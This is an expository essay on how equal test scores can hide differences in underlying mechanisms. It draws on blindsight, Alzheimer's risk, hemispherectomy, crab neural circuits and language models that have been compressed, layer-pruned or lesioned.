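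The contrast between the two methods is less clear than it seems, because each comparison uses only 33 trials on the blind side. With yes-or-no answers, GR identified 6 of the 7 shapes she reported seeing and 12 of the 26 she did not, so these results already leaned in the same direction as those with four labels. Someone guessing among three shapes would get 12 or more of 26 right about 12% of the time, so she is a weak example of blindsight. She also discussed the four labels with the experimenters over many practice trials, which may have shaped how she used them.

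In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau reply to Phillips by citing an experiment by Navindra Persaud and colleagues, who weakened the stimuli on GY's good side until he was equally accurate on both sides. He then reported awareness in 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet money on his answers for both sides, which suggests that he was not simply more cautious about the blind side. But on the blind side, his high bets were less closely tied to correct answers. He seemed to know that he was doing well overall without being able to tell which answers were right.

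Phillips can respond that GY applied a stricter standard to the blind side because the experience there was so unlike ordinary vision. Michel and Lau doubt this, since healthy people find it hard to use different standards for different places. On either view, GY's reports revealed a difference between two kinds of vision that his matched accuracy had hidden, but they can't establish that he experienced nothing at all on his blind side. Reports can also overstate awareness. Michel and Lau mention a patient who was at chance on four of five tasks but reported awareness more than half the time.

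Researchers can also use signal detection theory to check whether caution is the full explanation. If it is, a person's sensitivity estimated from two-interval choices should be √2 (about 1.4) times as large as an estimate from yes-or-no answers that allows for caution. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found this ratio for GY's good side and for moving stimuli on his blind side. But for stationary stimuli on his blind side, he was worse at saying whether something was there than his choices predicted. Phillips attributes this to GY's standard for saying yes shifting from trial to trial, which would make his yes-or-no sensitivity look lower than it was. Michel and Lau answer that the standard should then have shifted for moving stimuli too, unless GY had more experience of using motion on his blind side, and they know of no evidence that he had.

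## Equal performance from different brains

Behavioural tests could still detect the brain damage in PS and GY when they answered correctly, because PS was unusually slow at face tasks and GY reported seeing almost nothing on his blind side. Other differences were found only by scanning the brain, recording from its neurons or examining it after death. Most of these cases compare one individual with another, and nobody knows how each would have scored with a different brain, so a normal score could mean either that the person lost nothing or that the test missed a loss.

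### More brain activity for the same score

The ε4 variant of the APOE gene is the strongest known genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. *Patterns of Brain Activation in People at Risk for Alzheimer's Disease* (Bookheimer, Strojwas and colleagues, 2000) compared 16 carriers of ε4 with 14 people who had two copies of the common ε3 variant. The participants were 47 to 82 years old, and none had dementia.

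Two hours before the scan, carriers and non-carriers learned seven pairs of unrelated words over six rounds. After each round, they heard the first word of each pair and tried to recall the second. Carriers averaged 25.3 correct answers out of 42, and non-carriers 25.2. They then did another version of the task while functional MRI measured changes in blood flow, an indirect sign of neural activity. During recall, the signal in and around the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories, rose by 1.03% in carriers and 0.62% in non-carriers. Carriers also activated more brain regions, an average of 15.9 compared with 9.4 in non-carriers.

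The evidence that the two groups performed equally is weaker than their averages suggest. Individual scores varied so much that the data are compatible with a true difference of eight points in either direction. In the scanner, people recalled the words silently to keep their heads still, so nobody knows whether the two groups did equally well there. Carriers also remembered less of two short stories after 20 minutes, scoring 16.7 against 21.6 for non-carriers (p = 0.06). Both averages were in the normal range, but the test battery may already have been detecting a small loss.

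Two years later, the researchers retested 14 of the participants. Those who had activated more regions of the left hemisphere had declined more on a word-learning test (r = −0.65, p = 0.02), so the scan may have shown early signs of a loss that the first tests could not detect. But the correlations with two other memory tests were weak, and correcting for three tests would require a p-value below about 0.017. The analysis also pooled eight carriers with six non-carriers. If carriers both activate more regions and decline faster, activation could predict decline only because it indicates who carries the gene.

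Later studies disagree even about the direction of the difference. The review *Preclinical Alzheimer disease* describes several in which carriers showed extra activation that correlated with later memory decline. But *Reduced hippocampal activation during episodic encoding in middle-aged individuals at genetic risk* (Trivedi, Schmitz and colleagues, 2006) found less hippocampal activation in carriers, in a sample with an average age of 54. *Reduced brain activity during a working memory task* compared 24 carriers with 24 non-carriers, all overweight or obese, and found less activation in the carriers, although the researchers had predicted more. A review of midlife research, *APOE ε4-related differences in brain structure, function, and connectivity at midlife*, found that seven of ten functional MRI studies reported at least one significant difference. This criterion is lenient because,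 in most of the studies, a difference could have turned up in many places.

Age and difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. According to the Society for Neuroscience (2017), Karen Rodrigue and colleagues gave 31 carriers aged 20 to 86 a distance-judging task at several levels of difficulty. As the task became harder, older carriers adjusted their brain activity less than younger ones did, an age difference that did not appear in non-carriers.

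### What extra activation could mean

Bookheimer and colleagues interpreted the extra activation as compensation, with carriers working harder to reach the same score. As evidence, they noted that the groups differed more during recall, which takes effort, than while people listened to the word pairs. But the extra activity might instead reflect inefficiency, if weakened tissue has to be more active to do the same work, or noise, if some of it contributes nothing to the answer.

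The gene could also affect brain activity without any disease. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Pet Scans Detect Brain Differences In People At Risk For Alzheimer's* reports that the researcher Scarmeas found different activity patterns in carriers and non-carriers during a memory task, and considered both compensation and a simple genetic difference as explanations. Scarmeas had previously found APOE-related differences in healthy people of college age, which early Alzheimer's damage is unlikely to explain. Lower blood flow at rest could also look like extra activation, because the MRI signal is measured relative to the resting level. A rise of one unit is 2% from a baseline of 50 but 1% from a baseline of 100.

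Scans record activity without changing it, so they cannot easily separate these explanations. Disrupting the extra activity would be more informative. If carriers depend on it, their performance should fall, as E.L.'s did when researchers stimulated his healthy hemisphere. If the extra activity is noise, their performance should stay the same or improve.

### Alzheimer's changes without dementia

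At autopsy, pathologists look for two signs of Alzheimer's disease: *plaques* (clumps of protein between neurons) and *tangles* (twisted protein fibres inside neurons). In 1988 Robert Katzman and colleagues reported on the brains of 137 nursing-home residents with an average age of 85.5. Ten of them had scored in the top fifth of the residents on mental and practical abilities, yet their brains showed mild Alzheimer's disease, with about 80% as many plaques as the brains of residents with Alzheimer's dementia.

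Because 78% of the residents had dementia, being in the top fifth meant little more than not having it. A more demanding test might therefore have separated the ten from residents with healthy brains.

Repeated testing did detect a change in a similar group. *Clinico pathologic studies in dementia* (1988) describes nine very old people without dementia, six of whom had many plaques and other Alzheimer's changes. Five of the six had declined on yearly tests, but too little for a diagnosis. Many people decline somewhat at that age, so the result would be more convincing if compared with the rate of decline in the three people without these changes.

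Relatives and friends can notice a change early too. In *Very mild Alzheimer's disease*, researchers identified ten patients with very mild or "questionable" dementia using accounts from people who knew them. All ten had plaques and tangles at autopsy, while four people without dementia had essentially none.

Plaques are harder to detect from a person's behaviour than tangles. In *Clinico pathologic studies in dementia*, everyone with many tangles in the cortex had dementia, but the number of plaques did not distinguish well between people with and without it. *Neuropathological Indexes of Alzheimer's Disease in Demented and Nondemented Persons* also found that the severity of dementia was related to the density of tangles but not of plaques, although plaque density separated patients from people without dementia. Tests may therefore miss plaques partly because plaques alone do little to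 change how the brain produces answers.

### Reserve and its threshold

Katzman's team found that the ten residents had heavier brains and more large neurons than residents without Alzheimer's changes. They may have escaped the usual loss of neurons, or they may have started with more and so had a greater reserve. Researchers now often distinguish *brain reserve*, which is extra tissue, from *cognitive reserve*, which is the ability to use the remaining tissue more efficiently or flexibly.

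Either kind of reserve could produce a threshold. Suppose damage grows faster each year, reaching t² units after t years, and test scores stay normal until the damage exceeds a person's reserve.

| Years of disease | Total damage | Loss visible with a reserve of 25 | Loss visible with a reserve of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 36 | 11 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| 11 | 121 | 96 | 21 |

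The person with more reserve stays normal five years longer but then loses 21 points in the first year of visible decline, compared with 11 for the other person. These figures depend on the assumption that damage accelerates. If damage grew steadily, both people would decline at the same rate.

Repeating the same test won't detect the loss before the threshold, but a harder test can make the person reach the threshold sooner. If the harder test left the second person only 16 units to spare, the loss would start to show after four years instead of ten. Researchers can use reserve to explain any normal score after the fact, so to test the idea they have to estimate people's reserve in advance, for example from education or brain size, and predict whose scores will stay normal longest.

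### Adults with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere of the brain to control severe epilepsy. In *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain*, Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) studied six adults who had this operation in childhood. Both scales below have an average of 100.

| Patient | Hemisphere removed | Age at surgery | Verbal score | Perceptual score |
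| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HS1 | right | 7 years | 105 | 74 |
| HS2 | left | 6 years | 101 | 95 |
| HS3 | left | 8 years | 109 | 89 |
| HS4 | right | 11 years | 118 | 86 |
| HS5 | right | 4 years | 109 | 95 |
| HS6 | right | 3 months | 91 | 72 |

The verbal scores average 105.5, and even the two patients without a left hemisphere are in the normal range. But all six did worse on the perceptual scale, where the average is about 85, and HS1 and HS6 are in the lowest 5% of the population. This kind of surgery also typically weakens one side of the body and removes half the field of vision, which a basic neurological examination would detect. Conversation and verbal tests are therefore the only places where the loss is hard to see. The researchers chose high-functioning patients, so these scores do not represent the usual outcome.

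Kliemann and colleagues scanned the patients at rest and compared them with six matched volunteers and a reference group of 1,482 people. As in the split-brain scans, they measured functional connectivity, this time within and between seven standard networks of brain areas. Connectivity within the networks was normal, but connectivity between them was unusually strong, above the 95th percentile of the reference group in four patients and above the 90th in a fifth. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, found a similar increase in a high-functioning man who had lost the use of a hemisphere as an adult.

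This increase might help the remaining hemisphere compensate, but two findings cast doubt on that. In tentative results from Kliemann and colleagues, the patients with the greatest cognitive difficulties tended to have the largest increases. Also, some operations leave the diseased hemisphere in place but disconnect it from the other. *Intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere* reports that these isolated hemispheres keep recognisable networks, and that connectivity between those networks is even stronger than in the working hemisphere. An isolated hemisphere can hardly help the patient answer questions, so increased connectivity is not by itself evidence of compensation, and a normal-looking network is not evidence that the tissue is doing useful work.

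### A missing temporal lobe

EG, a woman with an advanced professional degree, was born without a left temporal lobe, probably because of a stroke around the time of birth. Nobody knew until she was 25, when doctors scanned her brain while treating her for depression. *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language* (Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues, 2022) reports her test results from her fifties. She got 99% on a grammar test and 97.6 on an aphasia battery, where a score below 93.8 indicates aphasia. Her verbal IQ was 130, higher than that of about 98% of people.

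The aphasia battery is weak evidence, because it is meant to detect serious language loss and someone with a mild problem could pass. The IQ result is better evidence, because that test can distinguish between people who are well above average. EG calls herself a "terrible speller", which could be an effect of the missing tissue, but many people with ordinary brains spell badly.

The scans showed a much larger difference. EG's right hemisphere responded to language much as the left does in most people. Her left frontal lobe was intact, but it responded no more to sentences than to strings of made-up words, in 2016 or three years later. It did respond normally to difficult sums, so the tissue was working. Tuckute and colleagues infer that language areas in the frontal lobe need those in the temporal lobe on the same side in order to develop. The inference rests on one person, and a few of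 the healthy volunteers also lacked a frontal response to language in their less dominant hemisphere.

EG's reading is normal too, although Li, Kean and colleagues (2023) found no area on either side of her brain that responded selectively to written words. Literate adults usually have such an area. AH, who lost hers as an adult, took longer to read a word with each extra letter. Timing EG on words of different lengths would show whether she has the same difficulty.

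EG writes that some health professionals told her, without further investigation, that she should have no more than a fifth-grade vocabulary. They made the opposite mistake to an examiner who trusts a normal score.

### The civil servant with hydrocephalus

A more famous case is weaker evidence. *Brain of a white-collar worker* (Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier, 2007) describes a man with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid that had enlarged the spaces inside his brain and left a thin layer of tissue around them. He was a married civil servant with two children, and he went to hospital only because of mild weakness in one leg. Kliemann and colleagues cite the case as an example of remarkably intact cognition.

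His IQ, however, was 75, and only about one person in 20 scores that low or lower. His verbal IQ was 84 and his performance IQ 70. The standard battery therefore detected a problem that his ordinary life, with a job and a family, had not revealed. The extent of the loss is also uncertain. Feuillet told New Scientist that the brain looked 50 to 75% smaller, but that the team had judged this by eye. Fluid can also compress tissue without destroying all the neurons in it, so a large reduction in volume does not mean an equal loss of neurons.

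### Many settings, one rhythm

It is hard to know whether two people's brains produce the same behaviour by different means. The question is easier to study in a much smaller circuit, the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that controls stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Part of it generates the *pyloric rhythm*, in which three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order.

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit with one model neuron for each group. They tried five or six strengths for each of the seven connections and five or six versions of each neuron, which gave 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits. To decide which circuits worked, they measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as cycle length, in 99 lobsters. They counted a simulated rhythm as normal if every feature was within two standard deviations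 of the lobsters' average.

The simulations produced 452,516 normal circuits, or 2.2% of the total. The criterion was fairly loose, since a cycle could last anywhere from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. But when the researchers picked one of these circuits, they found 633 whose rhythm was within 10% of its rhythm on all 15 features. Within that group, most of the connection strengths still ranged from zero to the maximum tested. Because of this degeneracy, even a precise measurement of the rhythm would not reveal which settings produced it.

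Nearly 98% of the circuits failed, so degeneracy does not mean that any settings will work. One connection was strong in very few of the working circuits, and it is also weak in real animals.

In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of simulations can establish how real circuits are built. A simulation can prove that different settings could work, but not that animals use them. Recordings provide some evidence that they do. In *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, Marder (2018) reports that many of the important settings vary two- to sixfold in experiments. Language models also have some spare capacity of this kind and can partly make up for a removed component without further training.

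### Pushing similar circuits until they fail

Circuits that behave alike under normal conditions may fail in different ways. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, isolated the crab neurons that set the pace of the rhythm and warmed them from 7°C to 31°C. At moderate temperatures, the neurons kept a regular rhythm, as they do in the intact circuit. Above 23°C, some sped up, others slowed, and many stopped.

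Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, did the same with acidity. They took the circuit from 15 crabs and changed the pH of the surrounding fluid in steps, from a normal 7.8 down to 5.5 (acidic) or up to 10.4 (alkaline). The rhythm generally survived between 6.1 and 8.8. At 5.5, some circuits kept going while others became weak or silent. Of two that failed in acid, one had a slow, weak rhythm at the alkaline extreme and the other had a strong one. These were out-of-range differences, as in the addition example, and a tester could expose them by leaving the usual conditions.

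Haley and colleagues attribute the different failures to different underlying settings, but the evidence is indirect. The rhythms varied from crab to crab even at normal pH, so the circuits were not performing identically to begin with. Each circuit went through the acid steps only once, so some of the variation in how they failed might be chance. Repeating the steps with the same circuit would show whether it fails the same way each time.

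A better-controlled experiment starts with circuits whose mechanisms are known. In *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*, researchers used artificial currents to make pairs of living neurons take turns firing. In one version, the active neuron stops inhibiting the silent one, and in the other, the silent neuron overcomes the inhibition. Both versions produce an alternating rhythm, but they are not equally robust when conditions change, which makes them the kind of positive control a stress test needs.

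A stress test uses up a system's spare capacity, so it should help most with slow or early damage that this capacity hides. Bookheimer and colleagues called their difficult memory task a "cognitive stress test", but it exposed a difference only in the scans. A task hard enough to make carriers' scores fall before other people's would be a behavioural test. Stress is less promising for EG because her right hemisphere may have enough capacity for language. BT's remaining centimetre of callosum may also have enough capacity, since he could do every task he tried. EG's performance might drop if she had to use language while doing something else that depends on the right hemisphere, but if her brain can do both as easily as other people's, only a scan will show the difference.

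## Language models with parts removed or compressed

Researchers can easily remove a chosen part of a language model, keep an undamaged copy and give both the same test, which is impossible with a person's brain. Developers also have a practical reason to shrink a model, because a smaller one costs less to run. They usually defend the smaller model by citing benchmark scores that have barely changed.

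Most language models are a stack of layers. Each token enters as a long list of numbers, and every layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the list. *Attention heads* produce part of the adjustment by bringing in information from earlier tokens, and a *feed-forward network* produces the rest by working on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

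Researchers remove or compress parts of a language model in four main ways. *Layer deletion* removes whole layers and connects those on either side. *Pruning* sets individual weights (the connection strengths) to zero, usually those that seem to matter least, although some researchers also use the word for deleting layers. *Quantisation* keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Going from 16 bits to 4, for example, reduces the number of possible values from 65,536 to 16, and each weight is rounded to the nearest one. *Silencing* sets the output of a single component, such as one attention head, to zero. The first three make a model cheaper to run, while silencing is mainly a way to find out what a component does.

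### The same score from different answers

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. After quantisation, 50 of its correct answers become wrong and 50 of its wrong answers become correct.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right before | 650 | 50 | 700 |
| Wrong before | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after compression, but 50 right answers have become wrong and 50 wrong answers have become right. Its score is still 70%, even though 100 results have changed. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) uses a table of such before-and-after counts to prove that accuracy cannot guarantee stable answers. In this example, anywhere from 0 to 600 results could have changed with the score staying the same.

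Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, used the term *flip* for an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They applied six quantisation schemes to several models and compared each quantised model with its original on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points, but as many as 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, which stored the weights in 8 bits, produced almost no flips. Including wrong answers that changed to different wrong answers would raise the multiple-choice figures by another 20 to 40%.

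Gains and losses can nearly cancel even though a wrong answer to a four-option question has only a one-in-three chance of becoming right if it changes at random. Dutta and colleagues found that models are less sure of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes a larger share of them. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark covering school and professional subjects, Llama-2-70B's preferred option led the runner-up by an average of 0.76 in probability when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. For a model with 600 right answers out of 1,000, those rates would turn 30 right answers wrong and change 53 wrong ones. If a third of the 53 became right, the score would fall by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers would have switched between right and wrong.

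The pattern is common in published results. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons with public question-by-question results. The typical share of questions that changed between right and wrong was about five times the typical difference in score. The scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right.

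Flips also make it harder to show that two models are equally accurate, because the more verdicts change, the more the difference in score depends on chance. Singh gives the number of questions needed to show that the scores differ by less than a chosen margin. For an 80% chance of success when the models really are equally accurate, it is roughly:

questions needed = 6.18 × share of verdicts that differ ÷ margin²

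With 10% of verdicts changed and a margin of 2 points, the test requires 6.18 × 0.10 ÷ 0.02², or about 1,550 questions. A margin of 1 point would require about 6,200. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found none with a margin set in advance.

A flipped answer does not necessarily mean that the model has lost knowledge. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work in which quantisation lowered confidence most on questions where the original model was already unsure, and almost any disturbance could change those answers.

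In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) tested 802 altered copies of 19 models and measured how far each copy's next-token probabilities had moved. The measure was *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute changes. If two candidate tokens go from 52% and 48% to 47% and 53%, the total variation is 5% and the top choice changes. A move from 90% and 10% to 85% and 15% has the same total variation but leaves the top choice unchanged. Across the copies, the share of top choices that changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. This held for quantisation, pruning, layer deletion and random noise. Counting changed choices is therefore a good way to detect that a model has been altered, but a poor way to find out what was done to it.

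The way answers are scored can matter even more. Singh changed only the rule for picking the final answer out of one model's text, and the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, a larger shift than any compression effect in the study. A tester who compares two versions of a model also has to use the same scoring rule for both.

### Deleting the deeper layers

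Deleting layers seems more drastic than rounding. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for the block of layers whose output most resembled its input, since removing that block should disturb the rest of the model least. They deleted this block, which was usually among the deeper layers, near the output, and then "healed" the model with a small amount of fine-tuning on ordinary web text.

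Llama-2 models kept most of their MMLU score until 45 to 55% of their layers had been removed. The limit was about 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. Past these limits, scores dropped sharply to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. A tester who used only MMLU would see little effect from the missing layers until the model was close to this drop.

Other tests showed the damage much earlier. Even after healing, the model's predictions of ordinary text became steadily worse as more layers were removed. In Llama-2-70B, any amount of deletion lowered scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. HellaSwag is also multiple-choice, so the format alone does not explain why MMLU scores did not fall as early. Dutta and colleagues found that flips on MMLU itself rose almost in proportion to the number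 of layers dropped from a smaller Llama-2 model, while accuracy hardly changed.

Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallower layers store facts and the deeper ones do more complicated computation. They also tested whether the damaged model simply had trouble writing long answers, by having it write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Its score still did not fall much until they had removed many layers. This test is less convincing because even the intact model scored only about 43% this way, compared with 69% when it answered directly.

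### What the damaged models can no longer do

Deleting layers badly damages long reasoning. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) deleted layers from Qwen3-8B, a model that can reason at length before answering. Its MMLU score declined gradually, but its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, dropped to nearly zero once 10% of the layers were gone. The paper describes the effect of deleting a single layer as a collapse in one place and as mild in another, but deleting two or three clearly does serious harm.

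Wang and colleagues also varied how much the model could write before answering, from 512 to 8,192 tokens. The intact model did better with a higher limit, but after two or three deletions, raising the limit brought little improvement. This test is useful because the questions stay the same and only the length of the reasoning changes.

The damaged models often repeated the same passage at least ten times. Qwen3-8B did this in 10% of its answers when intact and in all of them after one method had removed two layers. Fine-tuning on worked solutions eliminated the word-for-word repetition and improved accuracy, but accuracy stayed far below the original's, and the model still repeated the same reasoning in different words. Checking only for repeated text would have missed this remaining damage.

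In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then fine-tuned them on answers that the original models had written. A Llama model kept nearly 90% of its original score on multiple-choice benchmarks, but only 63.4% on tasks where it had to write a solution, a program or a summary.

Those two percentages are not quite comparable, because guessing props up multiple-choice scores. If a model falls from 80% to 72% on questions with two options, it has kept 90% of its score but only 22 of its 30 points above chance, which is 73%. A maths problem with no options has no such floor. The gap is therefore smaller than it appears, but the results on GSM8K leave little doubt that the loss is real. In a separate experiment, the researchers retrained every weight in the damaged models on problems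 of exactly this kind:

| Model | Intact score on GSM8K | Best score after deletion and retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 11.3% |

Shrestha and colleagues tested the models on 200 simple arithmetic problems, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token of each answer, so the models did not have to write anything long. Removing one layer near the middle of Llama substantially lowered its accuracy. Removing certain layers from Qwen left it unable to close brackets properly when writing code. Summaries of news articles were mostly unaffected.

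These models resemble the frontal patients who answered an examiner's questions well but failed at open-ended errands. But the patients could do each errand and had trouble organising them, while the models also could no longer do some of the steps. Researchers can tell the two kinds of failure apart by testing the steps separately, as Shrestha and colleagues did.

Quantisation can also worsen free conversation, though the evidence is weaker. Dutta and colleagues used MT-Bench, in which a model answers 80 two-part questions and GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten. Llama-2-70B scored 7.43 before quantisation and between 6.80 and 7.23 after it, depending on the scheme. In one answer, a 4-bit version that had to list only books published after 1980 included some from 1954. But one quantised version of a smaller model scored 0.35 higher than its original, which the researchers attributed to noise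 in the grading. Noise of that size makes it hard to rank the schemes, although all six lowered the larger model's score.

Standard benchmarks could also miss losses in a model's ability to handle long documents or less common languages, because most of their questions are short and in English. The evidence here does not fill that gap. Felicio included some Portuguese questions, for example, but they were machine translations used only as a control. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) reports that different models tend to lose their abilities in a similar order. If so, testers could save effort by starting with the abilities that usually fail first.

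### When other parts cover for the missing one

Silencing a language model's components one at a time can give the wrong answer about what each contributes, because later components sometimes compensate for the missing one. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* calls this "emergent self-repair". In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed an attention layer and found that another layer compensated, which they named the Hydra effect. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts.

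Self-repair requires no learning. The weights stay the same, and a later component responds differently because its input has changed. Suppose component A adds 3 points to the score of the correct token. A later component, B, normally adds nothing, but adds 2 points when A's contribution is missing. Silencing only A lowers the score by 1 point, and silencing only B doesn't change it. An experimenter who tested them separately would conclude that they hardly matter, but silencing both lowers the score by 3 points.

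Spare capacity can also hide the loss of a component. If components A and B always do the same job and either is enough, removing A doesn't affect task performance. This is a case of degeneracy. To distinguish it from self-repair, researchers can record B's activations before and after silencing A, since B's output changes in self-repair but may stay the same with spare capacity.

Damaging components one at a time can understate how much they matter together, as Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging Brains and Models*. They used OLMoE, a model whose layers each contain 64 small networks called experts, of which 8 handle any given token. They replaced the weights of one expert at a time with random numbers and tested how well the model judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. The intact model's judgements had a correlation of 0.57 with people's. They then set aside four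 experts that mattered for both meaning and grammar, and damaged the most important tenth of the others together, about 55 experts. None of these had lowered the correlation by more than 0.013 alone, and their separate losses add up to less than 0.3. Damaging them together lowered the correlation by 0.46, to 0.11. The experts may have compensated for one another's loss when damaged singly, or the random weights may have added noise that built up as more experts were damaged.

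Removing a single component can also exaggerate its importance. Setting its values to zero may give later layers an input unlike any they received in training, and the model may then fail for that reason even if the component did little. One check is to replace the values with their average instead of zero and see whether the result is the same.

### Aphasia tests for damaged models

Accuracy shows that a model has got worse but not how, so some researchers have turned to clinical aphasia tests, which sort language problems into detailed symptoms. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) used the Text Aphasia Battery, which adapts a clinical test to written answers. It tests connected writing, understanding of words and sentences, and repetition.

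The researchers worked with five models of about a billion weights each. Each lesion zeroed between 25% and 100% of one set of weights in one layer. The damaged models answered 20 prompts, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked which of 21 symptoms each answer showed. The full analysis covered 112,426 answers. For comparison, they also scored 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech by people with and without aphasia, on 19 of the symptoms.

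| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Model answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Straying off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

All the symptoms appeared in the models, but in very different proportions than in the human texts. The models also lacked the clusters of symptoms that define the classic types of aphasia. In a smaller set of texts that speech specialists had marked, 50 of 306 human texts but none of 255 model texts fitted one of these types. The number of loops is partly due to the method, because the models always produced the most probable next token, which encourages repetition. Roll and colleagues conclude that human aphasia depends on how the brain is organised and is not a general result of damage to a language system.

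The battery also missed some lesions. Damage in roughly the last third of the layers caused almost no symptoms. This fits the finding that models can lose many deep layers and keep their MMLU scores, but the battery does not test arithmetic or long reasoning, where the loss might have appeared. In a model with seven billion weights, knocking out a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, but zeroing a quarter of one set of feed-forward weights in several layers at once caused repetition loops in 41% of answers. Self-repair or spare capacity could explain why the single-layer lesions had no visible effect.

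Other researchers see a closer match with patients. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) tried to reproduce Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. A classifier trained on aphasic language assigned 80 to 95% of the models' outputs to the intended type. However, the researchers had trained the models on patients' speech before the test, so some of the resemblance may come from that training rather than the lesions.

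*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) dealt with a related problem by training its classifier to recognise an extra category for scrambled text of a kind no patient produces. The researchers searched for sets of attention heads whose silencing made a model sound aphasic when it told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich. They succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models. With 101 heads silenced, one model still said it knew the Cinderella story but could produce only fragments of it.

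Lesions that had produced Broca-like or Wernicke-like text on one task produced the same type in only 1 of 184 answers to other tasks, although the models' language was generally worse. The search had probably found heads that gave the desired result only on one prompt. A patient's aphasia is not confined to one story, so a claim to have reproduced it needs testing on prompts that were not used to choose the lesion.

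The heads also depended on one another. Restoring just one of them usually made the aphasia-like text disappear, but 80% of the resulting answers were scrambled and only 13% resembled healthy speech. A symptom can therefore disappear when a part is restored even if the model still isn't working properly.

The best evidence that damaged models partly match patients comes from picture naming. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compared 88 stroke patients with LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text. Both named the same 175 pictures, and the researchers added random noise to the model's weights, layer by layer. They predicted that the model would resemble patients in errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", but not errors of sound, such as "mat" for "cat", because it never assembles a word from its sounds.

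The results mostly agreed with the prediction. For six of eight response types, including correct answers, the pictures that tended to produce that response in patients also tended to produce it in the model, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. Sound-based substitutions and unrecognisable invented words showed no significant match, but invented words that resembled the target did, at about 0.35, even though they too are partly errors of sound. The correlations are modest, and the most common type of error on a picture, excluding failures to answer, was never the same in patients and the model. Some pictures, such as one of a stethoscope, may be hard for any system to name.

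### How these lesions differ from brain damage

Lesions in a language model are exact, as they were in the small networks that researchers damaged to test double dissociation. The undamaged original is still available, so researchers can compare every answer with the one the original gives, which they must do to count flips. A doctor who sees a patient score 70% after an injury can't know which questions that patient would have got right before it.

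Knowing exactly which part of a model was removed isn't enough to tell what that part did, as self-repair shows. But researchers can restore the part, remove a different one and repeat the test as often as they like, without practice or fatigue affecting the result.

A damaged model also stays the same unless someone retrains it, whereas a patient's brain may reorganise over months or years, as BT's may have done after his callosum surgery. Wang and colleagues tried retraining OLMoE, keeping the damaged experts fixed and training the intact ones. They used everyday conversations first, then examples from the test sets, holding back separate questions for scoring.

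| Test | Intact | Damaged | Retrained on conversations | Retrained on similar test items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar (accuracy) | 75.4% | 57.4% | 65.4% | 98.9% |
| Meaning (correlation with people's judgements) | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

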